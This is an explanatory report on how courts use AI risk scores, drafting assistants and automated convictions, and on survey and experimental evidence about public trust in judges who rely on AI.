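# Human oversight of AI in high-stakes judicial decisions: public trust, support and the limits of human review

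## How is AI used in courts, and where does the human stand?

Court staff register filings, book hearings, send notices and transcribe testimony, while judges read files, look up law, decide cases and write judgments. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now used in nearly all of this work. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) compares courts in Brazil, China and the United States and finds AI in core judicial functions such as research and drafting, in court management, and in dealings with the public. Heavy caseloads explain much of the uptake. Brazil had about 83.8 million active cases in 2023, and the average judge there closes more than 2,000 a year, or roughly 8.6 final rulings every working day. In China, the caseload has grown about thirtyfold since 1978, while the number of judges has tripled.

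Rule-makers nearly everywhere require a human judge to keep the final say when courts use AI. This requirement matters most for high-stakes decisions, which directly affect liberty, family life, safety or major property, such as bail, sentencing, parole or child custody. How much it protects people depends on what the AI system does and how the judge uses it.

### Three kinds of system

Before deciding, a judge may see a risk score, a statistical estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss court or face a new arrest. Ferrari and colleagues cite a count that found pretrial risk scores in all but four American states. The best-known score is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by the company Equivant and the subject of the American case State v. Loomis. Another prominent score is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which courts use before trial.

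COMPAS and the PSA, though both called AI, are closer to a points table than to a chatbot. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on how such tools work. Equivant publishes little about COMPAS, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it arrived at something close to a linear model, which gives each fact about the defendant a weight and adds up the weighted facts to produce the score. The PSA has nine factors, and their weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how each factor shifts the odds of a yes-or-no event. The method gives an odds ratio for each factor, and the designers seem to have rounded each ratio to a whole number so that the score is easy to add up by hand. In an invented example, if defendants who had missed an earlier hearing had 1.9 times the odds of missing the next one, that factor would count for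 two points.

In machine learning, by contrast, a computer tries many formulas on past cases and keeps the one with the smallest prediction error. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one such risk tool in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. It is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. Such tools are probably rare partly because the inputs are few and simple (age, criminal history, pending charges, employment), so complex methods have little extra pattern to find. Courts may also avoid these tools because they are opaque. Whatever the method, the output is a probability. Statistics alone cannot determine where "high risk" begins, so somebody has to decide. A cut-off of 20 per cent puts far more people in that category than one of 45 per cent. The lower cut-off identifies more people who would reoffend, but also wrongly flags more who would not.

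An AI assistant answers questions, summarises documents or drafts text for a judge. It is built on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce new text on request. The state court of Rio de Janeiro built an assistant called ASSIS and connected it to its case management system, so that a judge can ask for a summary of a file or a draft decision based on the file and earlier rulings. Brazil's Supreme Court has MARIA, which drafts summaries and headnotes for the justices to edit. An assistant can give different answers to the same request on different days, whereas a points table always gives the same facts the same score, even if that score is wrong. An assistant's draft may also read well but contain invented facts or precedents, called hallucinations.

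Systems that decide by themselves are much rarer, and the clearest legal example need not involve AI. In England and Wales, the *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* created the "automatic online conviction". An accused person receives an electronic notice, pleads guilty online and agrees to a conviction and a penalty. They are then convicted without a magistrate looking at the case, and regulations fix the fine in advance. The scheme covers only offences that are tried solely by magistrates, carry no prison term and are named in regulations made by ministers and approved by both Houses of Parliament. According to The Legal Education Foundation, ministers chose two offences for the pilot, travelling by train or tram without a ticket and fishing with an unlicensed rod. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the Ministry of Justice as limiting the scheme to defendants who opt in and offer no mitigating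 circumstances. The provision came into force in November 2023.

The government denied that anyone would be "sentenced by a computer or algorithm" under this scheme. The denial has some merit, because the software only applies a tariff that people wrote, but no human judges the individual case.

Hangzhou in China has gone further with Xiao Zhi 3.0 ("Little Wisdom"), which began with simple financial cases in 2019. Ferrari and colleagues report that it can now decide some e-commerce, product liability and copyright disputes, and that it handled one publicised case from start to finish in under 30 minutes. They rely on secondary literature for China and say it is unclear how far AI shapes Chinese decisions overall or whether a party can object to its use.

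Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on keeping prediction, recommendation, decision and execution separate, a distinction that helps classify these systems. COMPAS predicts, ASSIS recommends when it drafts a ruling, and the online conviction scheme decides. Execution can also be automatic. Emirates 24|7 (2026), in *Abu Dhabi Judicial Department reviews AI initiatives to advance judicial, notary services*, describes software that cancels the restrictions on an enforcement file once the debtor has paid.

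### One case from filing to sentence

Suppose prosecutors charge a 24-year-old man with burglary. He speaks little of the court's language and has missed a hearing once before. AI could be used at almost every step of his case. Some of those steps are routine court administration, which does not address the merits of the case. Others are preparatory tasks, which fall between administration and decision and can shape the outcome.

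| Step | What AI could do | Sort of work |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors file the charge | Read the document and fill in the court's register | Routine court administration |
| The court sets a hearing | Find a date, send reminders, translate the standard notice | Routine court administration |
| The judge prepares for the bail hearing | Calculate a risk score | Preparatory task |
| The judge releases or detains him | Recommend release or detention | High-stakes decision |
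| The parties exchange evidence | Search it, summarise it, build a timeline | Preparatory task |
| Witnesses testify | Transcribe, interpret, flag inconsistencies | Preparatory task |
| The judge researches the law | Find precedents and similar cases | Preparatory task |
| The court reaches a verdict | Suggest an outcome | High-stakes decision |
| The judge prepares the sentence | Work out the usual sentence, draft reasons | Preparatory task |
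| The judge passes sentence | Recommend or fix the sentence | High-stakes decision |
| The court issues the judgment | Format the text and remove names for publication | Routine court administration |

Some courts in the United States and China already use AI. Since 2016, Palm Beach County in Florida has used software to read filings and complete docket sheets, with a reported fourfold gain in speed and savings of about $2.5 million a year. Shanghai's System 206 transcribes criminal hearings, labels the speakers and helps judges check evidence. China's national Same Type Case Reference system can calculate an expected sentence from earlier cases.

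The boundaries between the table's categories are debatable. Members of an American Bar Association working group, whose guidance Ferrari and colleagues summarise, put transcription and the translation of foreign documents under court management, alongside scheduling. That seems right for standard notices but not for a witness's evidence, where a missing "not" can affect the verdict. In *Judges On AI*, the Texas federal judge Alan Albright similarly groups administrative work with organising materials for hearings and opinions, because help with either would give judges more time for contested issues. But organising a file also involves deciding what the judge sees first, and a summary leaves out things the judge may then never read. Scheduling can also affect a defendant's liberty, since someone in custody whose bail hearing is set three days later spends three more days in jail waiting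 for it.

### Where the human can stand

Abu Dhabi began running the first phase of a judicial AI platform in September 2026. Emarat Al Youm's *«قضاء أبوظبي» تبدأ التشغيل الفعلي للمرحلة الأولى من منصة الذكاء الاصطناعي القضائية* (2026) describes it as supporting judicial decisions under supervision. Such supervision can involve several different jobs.

A human in the loop is a person who must approve or make each decision that the AI system informs. Brazil's National Council of Justice adopted this approach for judgments in Resolution 615 of 2025, which requires judges to review AI-generated text before it enters a decision and bars them from asking a generative tool what the decision should be. When a judge departs from a system's recommendation, this is called an override.

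A human on the loop monitors the system as it runs and intervenes when something looks wrong. The National Center for State Courts, which advises American state courts, suggests starting with a few low-risk tasks under either arrangement. Monitoring suits a court register, where a clerk can correct occasional errors without approving every entry. The English online conviction allows intervention only after the event. A magistrates' court may set aside a conviction that appears unjust, either on its own initiative or at the request of the convicted person or the prosecutor. A single magistrate can grant that relief but cannot refuse it alone; a refusal has to go to a differently composed court, where the parties may attend and argue. These are decent protections for someone who complains, but no magistrate has to look at a case that nobody raises.

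People can also oversee a system as a whole by choosing which uses to allow, setting thresholds, and testing afterwards how it performed. Brazil requires periodic audits of high-risk court systems, records of each system from development to retirement, and an entry in the national register, Sinapses. An audit can reveal patterns that a judge would not notice one case at a time, such as a score that errs more often for one group of defendants, but it comes too late for defendants who have already been detained.

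A court can combine all of these arrangements, as Brazil does, but an arrangement's label is a poor guide to how free the human is. Ferrari and colleagues, drawing on forthcoming work by Ernest Lim and Ilya Akdemir, describe FaXin, a national AI model that China's Supreme People's Court introduced in 2024. When a judge's decision differs from its recommendation, the system alerts a supervisor, and the record counts towards the judge's performance review. The judge is formally in the loop but risks a worse review with each override. Meaningful human review requires a reviewer who has the authority, information, time and competence to reach a different result, and who sometimes does.

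### Three questions about performance

People arguing over whether AI "works" in court tend to conflate three questions that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate. In their notation, X is the recorded facts, such as age, charge and criminal history. U is relevant information that a judge may notice but the record lacks, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε is noise, such as the judge's fatigue or a defendant's manner. The tool's prediction is f(X), and the judge's is g(X, U, ε). The judge therefore has more relevant information than the tool but can also be misled by noise. The decision, D, is a further step, because a judge may weigh deterrence or just punishment as well as risk.

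Researchers test how well the tool predicts by comparing f(X) with what defendants later did. Plain accuracy is a poor measure because, if 5 per cent of people reoffend, a tool that predicted that nobody would reoffend would be right 95 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. A systematic review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. These tools have real predictive power, but their predictions about any one defendant are far from certain. The data on reoffending are also imperfect, since many crimes go unreported and arrest figures depend partly on how much policing an area gets.

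It is harder to establish whether the tool predicts better than the judge. Courts learn how released defendants behave but never how detained ones would have behaved, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. A detention order also doesn't reliably show what the judge predicted, because the judge may have had other reasons for it. Laboratory comparisons avoid both problems by giving volunteers and an algorithm the same short list of facts, but this removes U and most of ε, which make up most of the difference between deciding a case in court and making a prediction from a data table.

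The remaining question, and the one that bears on the human in the loop, is whether judges decide better with the tool than without it. Good answers to the other two questions do not settle this. Judges may ignore an accurate tool, in which case it changes nothing. A tool that beats the average judge could still make a good judge's decisions worse if that judge stops attending to U. A mediocre tool might help if judges relied on it only where their own judgment was weak. Answering this question requires watching judges work with the advice, as researchers have done in a randomised field trial of the PSA.

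### Trust, support, procedural justice and legitimacy

Public opinion of these systems is separate from how well they work. A safeguard can reassure people without catching errors, or the reverse.

Trust is willingness to rely on a decision-maker when the outcome matters and nobody can fully check it. Support is approval of a stated use of AI in courts, and a person can support a use without trusting the AI. For example, a woman may be glad that her local court has a chatbot that answers when the office is shut, but still call the clerk to confirm the hearing date it gave her. She would say yes if asked whether courts should offer a chatbot, so a survey with only that question would miss her lack of trust. People can hold a similar view of AI that advises judges. Ferrari and colleagues quote a participant in a 2025 study by Anna Fine, Emily Berthelot and Shawn Marsh who wanted judges to use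 AI for guidance, but added that judges "shouldn't base their final decision on the AI's suggested action".

Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how a court reached its decision, whatever the outcome. The man charged with burglary might lose his bail application and still think the hearing was fair because the judge listened to him and gave reasons. Legitimacy is the belief that the court has the right to decide and that people ought to obey it. This belief can survive a hearing that seems unfair. A defendant who thinks the judge merely read out a computer's score may still turn up for trial because he accepts that the court is entitled to try him.

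## Do people trust AI in serious cases?

Few people would let AI decide a serious case by itself, and about half of Americans would keep it out of such decisions altogether. Yet in one American poll, more than four in ten said they would rather face an AI judge than a human one, and mock jurors in Japan sentenced no differently when a judge and an AI system swapped recommendations. Much of the conflict between these findings comes from how researchers asked the question and what people were comparing AI with.

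### Polls on AI in court

In a November 2025 National Center for State Courts poll of 1,000 registered voters, 51 per cent said AI would hurt state courts and 31 per cent said it would help. Each answer combined several claims about AI, so it is hard to know what the majority objected to. A voter who expected both faster hearings and more mistakes, for example, had to choose one answer or the other. The totals also do not separate routine court administration from sentencing, and a person might welcome AI in one but not the other.

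Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 American adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026 about decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final call in these decisions without human supervision. Between 45 and 54 per cent, depending on the decision, wanted no AI involved at all. The share who would let AI assist but not make the final call was 34 per cent for hiring but only 26 per cent for parole. The three shares for parole total less than 90 per cent, so some people must have given another answer or none.

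The question about AI making the final decision comes close to measuring trust, since it concerns relying on AI when nobody checks it. The question about AI assistance measures support. Only a minority support AI assistance in parole decisions, even though a human would still decide.

The company PureSpectrum ran the Rutgers survey online and filled quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region, rather than drawing names at random from the whole population. Such a nonprobability sample may differ from the public in ways that nobody measured, and the researchers could reweight their data only for traits they knew about, such as education and internet use. The exact percentages therefore deserve some caution. Still, it is hard to imagine a bias large enough to hide majority support for AI parole decisions. The previous year's results were also similar, with Rutgers University researchers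 finding in the summer of 2025 that 7 to 9 per cent of New Jersey residents would let AI make the final decision on the same five matters.

Familiarity with AI has not removed this reluctance. In the 2026 survey, 72 per cent had used a major AI tool and 27 per cent used one daily. Some 46 per cent had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, several times the share who would let it decide parole. Respondents also knew little about the technology. When asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they scored 48 per cent on average, roughly what guessing would produce on a true-or-false test. Daily users scored 49 per cent. Many who rejected AI in parole decisions may have been picturing a chatbot, but a parole board is more likely to use a short points table.

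People want human oversight of AI in healthcare as well as in courts. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 American adults. Respondents were generally open to AI in medical and especially administrative tasks, but most did not want it to work without human oversight. For tasks like diagnosis and treatment, 60 per cent were uncomfortable with its use and 30 per cent were comfortable.

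Americans had doubts about risk scores well before chatbots became common. Pew Research Center's *Attitudes toward algorithmic decision-making* (2018) describes a program that compares people up for parole with others who have criminal convictions and "assigns a score that helps decide whether they should be released". In Pew's survey, 42 per cent thought this acceptable and 56 per cent did not. About half thought the score would be fair, though only one in ten thought it very fair, and 49 per cent thought it would be effective. The survey of 4,594 adults ran from 29 May to 11 June 2018 and had a margin of error of 2.4 percentage points, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Public attitudes toward algorithms shaped by privacy concerns, desire for ‘human element’*.

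The difference between Pew's 42 per cent and the 26 per cent in the Rutgers survey does not show that support has fallen, because the questions and samples were different. Pew described a risk score and asked whether it was acceptable, while the Rutgers researchers asked what role AI should have.

Pew also asked people for their reasons. Among those who rejected the parole score, 26 per cent said that every person or circumstance is different, and 25 per cent that people change or that the program might have poor information about them. Only 12 per cent mentioned the lack of human involvement and 9 per cent unfair bias or profiling. One woman objected to "determining a person's future based on another person's choices". Her objection applies to any statistical prediction, however accurate, so it would remain even if a judge read the score carefully. A judge could do more about poor information,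 for instance by noticing that a criminal record belongs to somebody else.

### Why 43 per cent would prefer an AI judge

The Harris Poll's *Americans' Verdict* reports the most favourable result for AI. In its survey of 2,002 Americans from 31 March to 4 April 2023, 43 per cent agreed that for a "potential court hearing" they "would prefer an AI judge rather than a human one". Majorities also agreed that AI could provide more equitable sentences (59 per cent), counter human error and bias (60 per cent) and prevent long waits for hearings (62 per cent).

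The Harris result is closer to the Rutgers result than it looks, since 57 per cent of Harris respondents did not endorse the statement. Wording probably explains much of the remaining difference. Harris asked people whether they agreed with a statement, and survey respondents tend to agree with statements whatever the subject. The statement compared an AI judge with a human one and left out a human judge helped by AI, which a quarter of the Rutgers sample accepted for parole. Respondents may also have taken "potential court hearing" to mean something like a speeding ticket, whereas parole always concerns someone's liberty.

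The two questions also call for different comparisons. Suppose a man trusts neither the courts nor AI, and rates the courts three out of ten for fairness and AI four. If he has to choose between them, he picks the AI judge. He can also tell the Rutgers researchers to keep AI out of parole without contradicting himself, because four out of ten is still a poor mark.

Many of the people Harris surveyed thought poorly of the courts. 79 per cent agreed that courts seek to be impartial but fail to provide equal justice, and 58 per cent knew someone whom a court had treated unfairly. Distrust of American courts has persisted since then. *Americans' thumbs-down verdict on SCOTUS* (Lotz, 2026) reports a September 2026 Gallup poll in which 61 per cent disapproved of the Supreme Court's work and 34 per cent approved. The poll is only indirect evidence about criminal trials, since people may dislike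 the Supreme Court's rulings and still trust their local judge. Libby Rodney, Harris's chief strategy officer, suggested that discontent with the Supreme Court could be spreading to the rest of the system.

The appeal of an AI judge seems to lie mainly in its supposed neutrality. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens in spring 2026 how much they trusted AI with different kinds of decision. It found that 32 per cent had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in AI to make unbiased decisions, compared with 23 per cent for ethical ones. Both are minorities, but the difference fits the Harris result, because people who see bias as the courts' main fault have a reason to consider an AI judge even if they doubt its ethics. Rodney warned that this neutrality is partly an illusion, because AI reflects the values and biases of the people who make it.

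If distrust of courts drives people towards AI, those who trust courts least should be the most willing to accept it. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) checked this in Germany in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*. In June 2025 they gave 488 people a story in which a landlord and a tenant go to court and an AI tool mediates their dispute without a human judge. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether the benefits of such mediation outweighed the risks. The average was 3.28, which is slightly favourable.

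Kieslich and colleagues used regression to estimate how each attitude related to this rating while holding the others constant. A one-point increase in the perceived fairness of AI was associated with an increase of 0.31 in acceptance. For the perceived fairness of the German legal system, the increase was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. People who thought the courts unfair were, if anything, slightly less accepting. Personal experience of discrimination made no detectable difference either.

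This counts against the simple version of the explanation, in which distrust of courts leads directly to trust in AI. It is weaker evidence against the version with the marks out of ten, because the German participants weighed AI's benefits against its risks and did not have to choose between AI and a judge. A low opinion of judges should matter most when people face that choice. A rent dispute also has lower stakes than a possible prison sentence. The question remains open for Americans facing a criminal court, since the Harris figures cover both distrust and preference but cannot show that one causes the other.

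The Harris question might also get a different answer if it were repeated today. Harris polled Americans in 2023, when most had little experience of chatbots. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Americans who told Rutgers University researchers that they felt angry about AI rose from 19 to 30 per cent.

### How AI changes people's view of a judge

Courts are much more likely to give judges AI tools than to replace judges with AI. In *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) tested how people react to judges using these tools. They recruited 1,800 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. Half read about a bail decision and half about a sentencing decision, with about 300 Black, 300 Hispanic and 300 white participants in each half.

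Each participant read one of three short stories, chosen at random, in which a judge relied entirely on their own expertise, used both their expertise and an AI tool, or relied fully on the tool. A human made the decision in every version, so even the judge who relied fully on the tool was formally a human in the loop, despite not reviewing its output.

Participants then picked words from a list to match the story. Positive words such as "honesty" scored plus one, neutral words such as "procedure" zero, and negative words such as "biased" minus one. Participants also answered questions about procedural justice and legitimacy on scales from 1 to 5. The averages below combine bail and sentencing.

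| Measure | Expertise only | Expertise and AI | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.24 | 3.14 |
| Procedural justice (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.35 | 3.21 |
| Word score | 7.20 | 5.59 | 1.41 |

Ratings on all three measures fell as the judge relied more on AI, and none of the drops is likely to be due to chance. The drops in legitimacy were small, however. Compared with a judge who used expertise alone, a judge who also consulted AI was rated 0.20 standard deviations lower on legitimacy, and one who relied fully on AI was rated 0.41 lower. The standard deviation measures how much individual ratings vary. A randomly chosen reader of the expertise-only story would give a higher legitimacy rating than a randomly chosen reader of the story in which the judge also consulted AI about 56 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. With full reliance on AI,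 the figure is about 61 per cent. The effects on procedural justice were almost the same size, at 0.19 and 0.43 standard deviations.

The word scores show a much stronger reaction, with gaps of 0.40 and 1.24 standard deviations. The make-up of the scales probably explains the difference. Only one of the seven legitimacy questions was about the judge in the story, while the other six were about judges in general, with statements such as "Judges are fair and impartial". A single vignette is unlikely to change someone's opinion of the whole profession. Three of the four procedural justice questions were also general. The word scores are therefore probably the better guide to what people thought of this judge, and the legitimacy scores the better guide to how far one such judge damages the standing of judges as a group. People's word choices suggest that they mind a good deal when a judge hands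 the decision to a machine, and quoting only the legitimacy result would hide this.

Participants disliked full reliance on AI more in sentencing (word score 0.81) than in bail (2.08). In written comments, many wanted the tool to stay in a supporting role, and several doubted that it could take account of mitigating circumstances.

### Differences by race

Fine and colleagues report that Black participants trusted AI-assisted decisions more than white and Hispanic participants did, and saw them as fairer. But in the detailed results, the gap in legitimacy ratings did not vary detectably with how much AI the judge used. Black participants gave an average rating of 3.30, against 3.21 from white and 3.19 from Hispanic participants, a gap of 0.20 to 0.25 standard deviations. They rated judges somewhat higher even when the story contained no AI, so the legitimacy scores cannot show that they preferred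 AI.

The procedural justice scores are less consistent. For the judge who relied fully on AI, Black participants gave the lowest average of the three groups in the bail story (3.09) and the highest in the sentencing story (3.49). Some of this may be chance, since each average comes from only about a hundred people and it is hard to see why the same group would resent AI's influence on bail but welcome it in sentencing.

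Participants trusted AI more when they thought judges trusted it. Each extra point of trust they attributed to judges was associated with 0.38 points more trust of their own among white participants and about 0.65 points more among Black participants. Black participants were more trusting than white participants if they believed judges had a fair amount of trust in AI, but less trusting if they believed judges had very little. Fine and colleagues conclude that a judge's endorsement could raise public trust. That may be right, but they did not vary the endorsement experimentally, and people who already trust AI may assume that judges do too.

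Findings from other studies differ in direction. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a review of 251 studies by Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), summarises 2024 work by Kim and Peng that found a general aversion to AI judges but more approval among racial and ethnic minorities. In the Harris poll, 79 per cent of Black and 68 per cent of Hispanic respondents knew of unfair treatment in court. Harris reports that most people with such experience, particularly Black and Hispanic people, would take their chances with an AI judge.

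Pew Research Center found in 2018 that 61 per cent of Black adults thought an automated parole score unfair, compared with 49 per cent of white and 38 per cent of Hispanic adults. In the same survey, Black adults were much more likely than white adults to call an automated personal finance score fair (45 per cent against 25), so a general suspicion of algorithms does not explain their view of the parole score.

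A bad experience of the courts can make people more open to AI, because they want someone other than the usual judge, or more wary of it, because a risk score is calculated from those judges' past decisions. One of Fine and colleagues' participants raised the second concern: "Too many incorrectly ruled cases would be used to help AI make decisions". The findings would be consistent if people think of the first reason when asked about an "AI judge" and the second when asked about a score that compares a prisoner with earlier offenders, but no researcher has tested this by putting both questions to the same people. Until someone does, courts would be unwise to introduce a risk score on the assumption that Black defendants will welcome it.

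### What people do with a machine's advice

People who say they distrust AI may still act on its advice. In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) asked Japanese adults to decide a case rather than state an opinion. Japan suited this study because its citizens sit with professional judges in some criminal trials and help choose the sentence. The researchers ran two online experiments in December 2023, with 1,735 and 1,731 people.

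Participants read about a murder and were told that an experienced judge and an AI system trained on extensive case law had received the same information and disagreed. Half were told that the judge favoured prison and the AI a suspended sentence, and the other half were told the reverse. Participants then chose a point on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison). The researchers also varied the facts of each case. In the first experiment, a woman killed her husband either after regular domestic violence or because she was fed up with his chronic illness. In the second, a man killed his mother either because she had terminal cancer and wanted to die or because she was pressing him to leave the house.

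Watamura and colleagues found in two experiments that swapping the judge's and the AI's recommendations made no detectable difference to people's responses, even when there were mitigating circumstances. They had expected people to side with the judge in such cases, since these seem to call for human understanding. The mitigating circumstances themselves had a large effect, lowering the average response from 5.20 to 3.43 in the first experiment and from 5.98 to 3.64 in the second.

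Mock jurors may have trusted the AI as much as the judge, or they may have ignored both. Either would produce the same result, because the judge and the AI always gave opposite recommendations, which would cancel out if jurors trusted them equally. To tell which happened, the researchers would have needed a group that received no advice, or one advised by only the judge or only the AI. The strong effect of the facts suggests that many participants made up their own minds.

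The researchers excluded anyone who answered any of three simple questions about the story incorrectly, leaving 787 people in the first experiment and 860 in the second, about half of those who took part. They also analysed the full sample and published the results in an appendix. Watamura and colleagues contrast their result with earlier experiments in which people preferred human judges, including work by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia that measured a fairness gap. They suggest that journals may have favoured studies showing an aversion to algorithms, leaving similar null results unpublished. Their experiments also differ in that the jurors kept the decision for themselves, and someone willing to listen to an AI system's advice about a stranger could still refuse to be judged by one.

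*Judged by Robots* (Locci and Massoni, 2025) puts participants closer to the position of someone facing punishment. It uses a public good game, in which players typically receive some money and decide how much to put into a shared pot. The pot grows and everyone gets a share, so a player does best by contributing little while the others pay. Here, either a human or an algorithm could punish players who broke a rule.

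Rule-breakers preferred an algorithm to a human punisher when they had committed a large violation and the severity of the penalty was uncertain. They may have feared that a human would punish out of anger. People rated human and algorithmic penalties as similarly fair, except that they rated a human punisher as fairer for choosing a milder penalty. If this carries over to courts, people value a human judge partly for the chance of mercy, and a judge who always applied the recommended penalty would lose that advantage.

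The human punishers were usually reluctant to delegate to the algorithm, but they did so more readily when they had no discretion over the size of the penalty. That seems reasonable, since a person who can only apply a fixed penalty gives up little by delegating.

### Why real defendants might react differently

A fine in a game has much lower stakes than a prison sentence, and a vignette has lower stakes still. Fine and colleagues' participants read about somebody else's bail hearing, whose outcome did not affect them. The man charged with burglary would go home or to jail, and the result might well affect his opinion of the tool. Fine and colleagues cite research in which people found algorithmic decisions more legitimate when the outcome was favourable. A defendant may have no complaint about the tool if the judge releases him on the strength of a low score, but may want to know exactly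 how the score was calculated if the judge detains him.

Vignettes also leave out most of what makes a hearing feel fair or unfair. In a real hearing, a defendant can speak, see whether the judge is listening and have a lawyer challenge the score. If the judge looks at the screen throughout, the defendant may feel that nobody heard him, even if the judge gave the score little weight. A judge who explains why the score doesn't fit the defendant's circumstances might increase his confidence in the hearing. A reader who learns only that the judge "used AI" cannot react to any of this. Fine and colleagues also point out that trust develops over repeated dealings, which a single story cannot reproduce.

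Readers of the stories are also told that the judge used AI and how much, which defendants may never learn. A defendant cannot lose trust because of a risk score until he finds out about it. Polls and vignettes therefore show how people might react to AI use that a court discloses, but they provide little evidence of how trust would change if defendants discovered afterwards that a court had used AI without telling them.

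Finally, the people who answer online surveys differ from those who appear in criminal courts. More than a third of Fine and colleagues' participants held a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, and all had the time and reading skills to complete a questionnaire. Rating a judge's legitimacy at 3.24 rather than 3.32 also had no consequences for them. In court, people who see a judge as less legitimate might miss a hearing, break a bail condition or appeal, and none of these studies measured whether AI changes how often those things happen.

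## How far does a human final say make AI decisions acceptable?

Fewer than one in ten people in the 2026 Rutgers survey would let AI decide parole alone, while about a quarter would let it assist a human who makes the final call. A human final say therefore raises support, but leaves it well short of a majority. It is less clear what people think the human adds. A judge with the final say may check the AI's work, listen to the defendant, give reasons, or take the blame if the decision turns out badly. Experiments have tested some of these functions separately, and the results suggest that people will accept a decision formally made by a human even when that human did little checking.

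### Human judges and AI judges

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) measured how much less fair a case seems to people when an algorithm decides it instead of a human. In September 2020 they gave each of 1,710 Americans one of three stories about a man called John Smith. In the first, John wants a refund for a $2,500 camera that he says arrived with a smudge on the lens, and the dispute goes to arbitration. In the second, police find four pounds of marijuana in his car and he asks for bail. In the third, he waves a gun at a teller while robbing a bank, she dies of a heart attack, and he faces five to fifteen years in prison for manslaughter. John loses in every story: he is denied the refund, denied bail or given the maximum sentence.

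The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, and described both as highly competent. They also varied whether John had a hearing. In a hearing with the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for it. The third thing they varied was whether anyone could follow the decision. In the "interpretable" version, the decision-maker used a flowchart, so John could see how much each factor counted and what would have changed the result. In the other version, the process was too complex to describe simply.

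Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and gave human decision-makers 0.47 points more than algorithms on average. The gap was 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence. The differences between these three figures could easily be due to chance, even though sentencing calls for moral judgment and the refund depended on whether a lens had a smudge. The type of case affected ratings more than whether a human or an algorithm decided it. An algorithm deciding bail scored about 4.2, while a human arbitrator deciding the refund scored about 3.6. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration, though their experiment could not test this.

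A hearing raised the fairness rating by 0.30 points, and an interpretable decision raised it by about the same amount. To find out whether these features helped human judges more than algorithms, the researchers ran a larger experiment in March 2021 with 5,086 people and only the bail story. This time, people rated human judges 0.58 points fairer than algorithms. A hearing added 0.29 points and an interpretable decision 0.30, with no detectable difference between human and algorithmic judges. An algorithm with both features was rated statistically no differently from a human with neither, a result Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting".

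The offset works only if the human judge offers less than the AI judge. When both held a hearing, the human still led by about 0.65 points. A court could therefore close the gap if its AI judge offered people more than its human judges do now, which is possible where human judges decide from written submissions alone or give few reasons.

These results might seem to suggest that people mark AI down because it cannot listen. Chen and colleagues found little support for that. They asked participants how accurate and thorough the judge was, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel that he had a good chance to put his arguments. They then estimated how much of the fairness gap each belief explained:

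| Belief about the judge | Share of the fairness gap |
|---|---|
| It decides accurately | 29.3% |
| It considered all relevant facts | 27.3% |
| It understood John's perspective | 12.0% |
| John had a good chance to put his arguments | 2.0% |

The estimates depend on the strong assumption that nothing else shaped both these beliefs and the fairness ratings. The researchers adjusted for trust in legal authorities, but someone who dislikes machines might rate an algorithm poorly on every question, so the percentages are rough. Still, 2 per cent is so low that the chance to speak is unlikely to be the main reason people prefer a human.

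People seem to prefer human judges largely because they expect better decisions from them. They also value being heard and being able to follow the decision, whoever makes it. A judge who silently approves an AI system's output provides neither, and improves the decision only if they do some checking. If the judge in the burglary case just signs a recommendation for detention, the defendant has a human decision-maker but no hearing or explanation. In the bail experiment, those two things together mattered as much as having a human judge. Applying these findings to a judge who approves AI output is an inference, because Chen and colleagues compared human judges with AI judges and did not test a judge who uses AI.

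### How much work the human has to do

In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) varied how much the human contributed. They recruited 1,598 Americans through MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In one scenario, a police officer decides whether to search everyone in a small area for weapons. In the others, a school admissions board selects pupils who are likely to graduate, and an immigration officer sends refugees where they are likely to find work. None of the scenarios involves a court, so applying the results to trials requires caution.

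Each participant read all three stories under one of four arrangements. In the first, a human analysed the material and decided. In the second, an algorithm gave its assessment, but the human always did a separate analysis before deciding. In the third, the human had the same power to decide but usually relied on the algorithm without analysing the case. In the fourth, the algorithm decided and no human could override it. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7 without learning the outcome.

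| Setting | Human only | AI, and human always analyses | AI, and human usually relies on it | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
| School admission | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 |
| Refugee placement | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 |
| All three | 4.89 | 5.20 | 4.84 | 4.64 |

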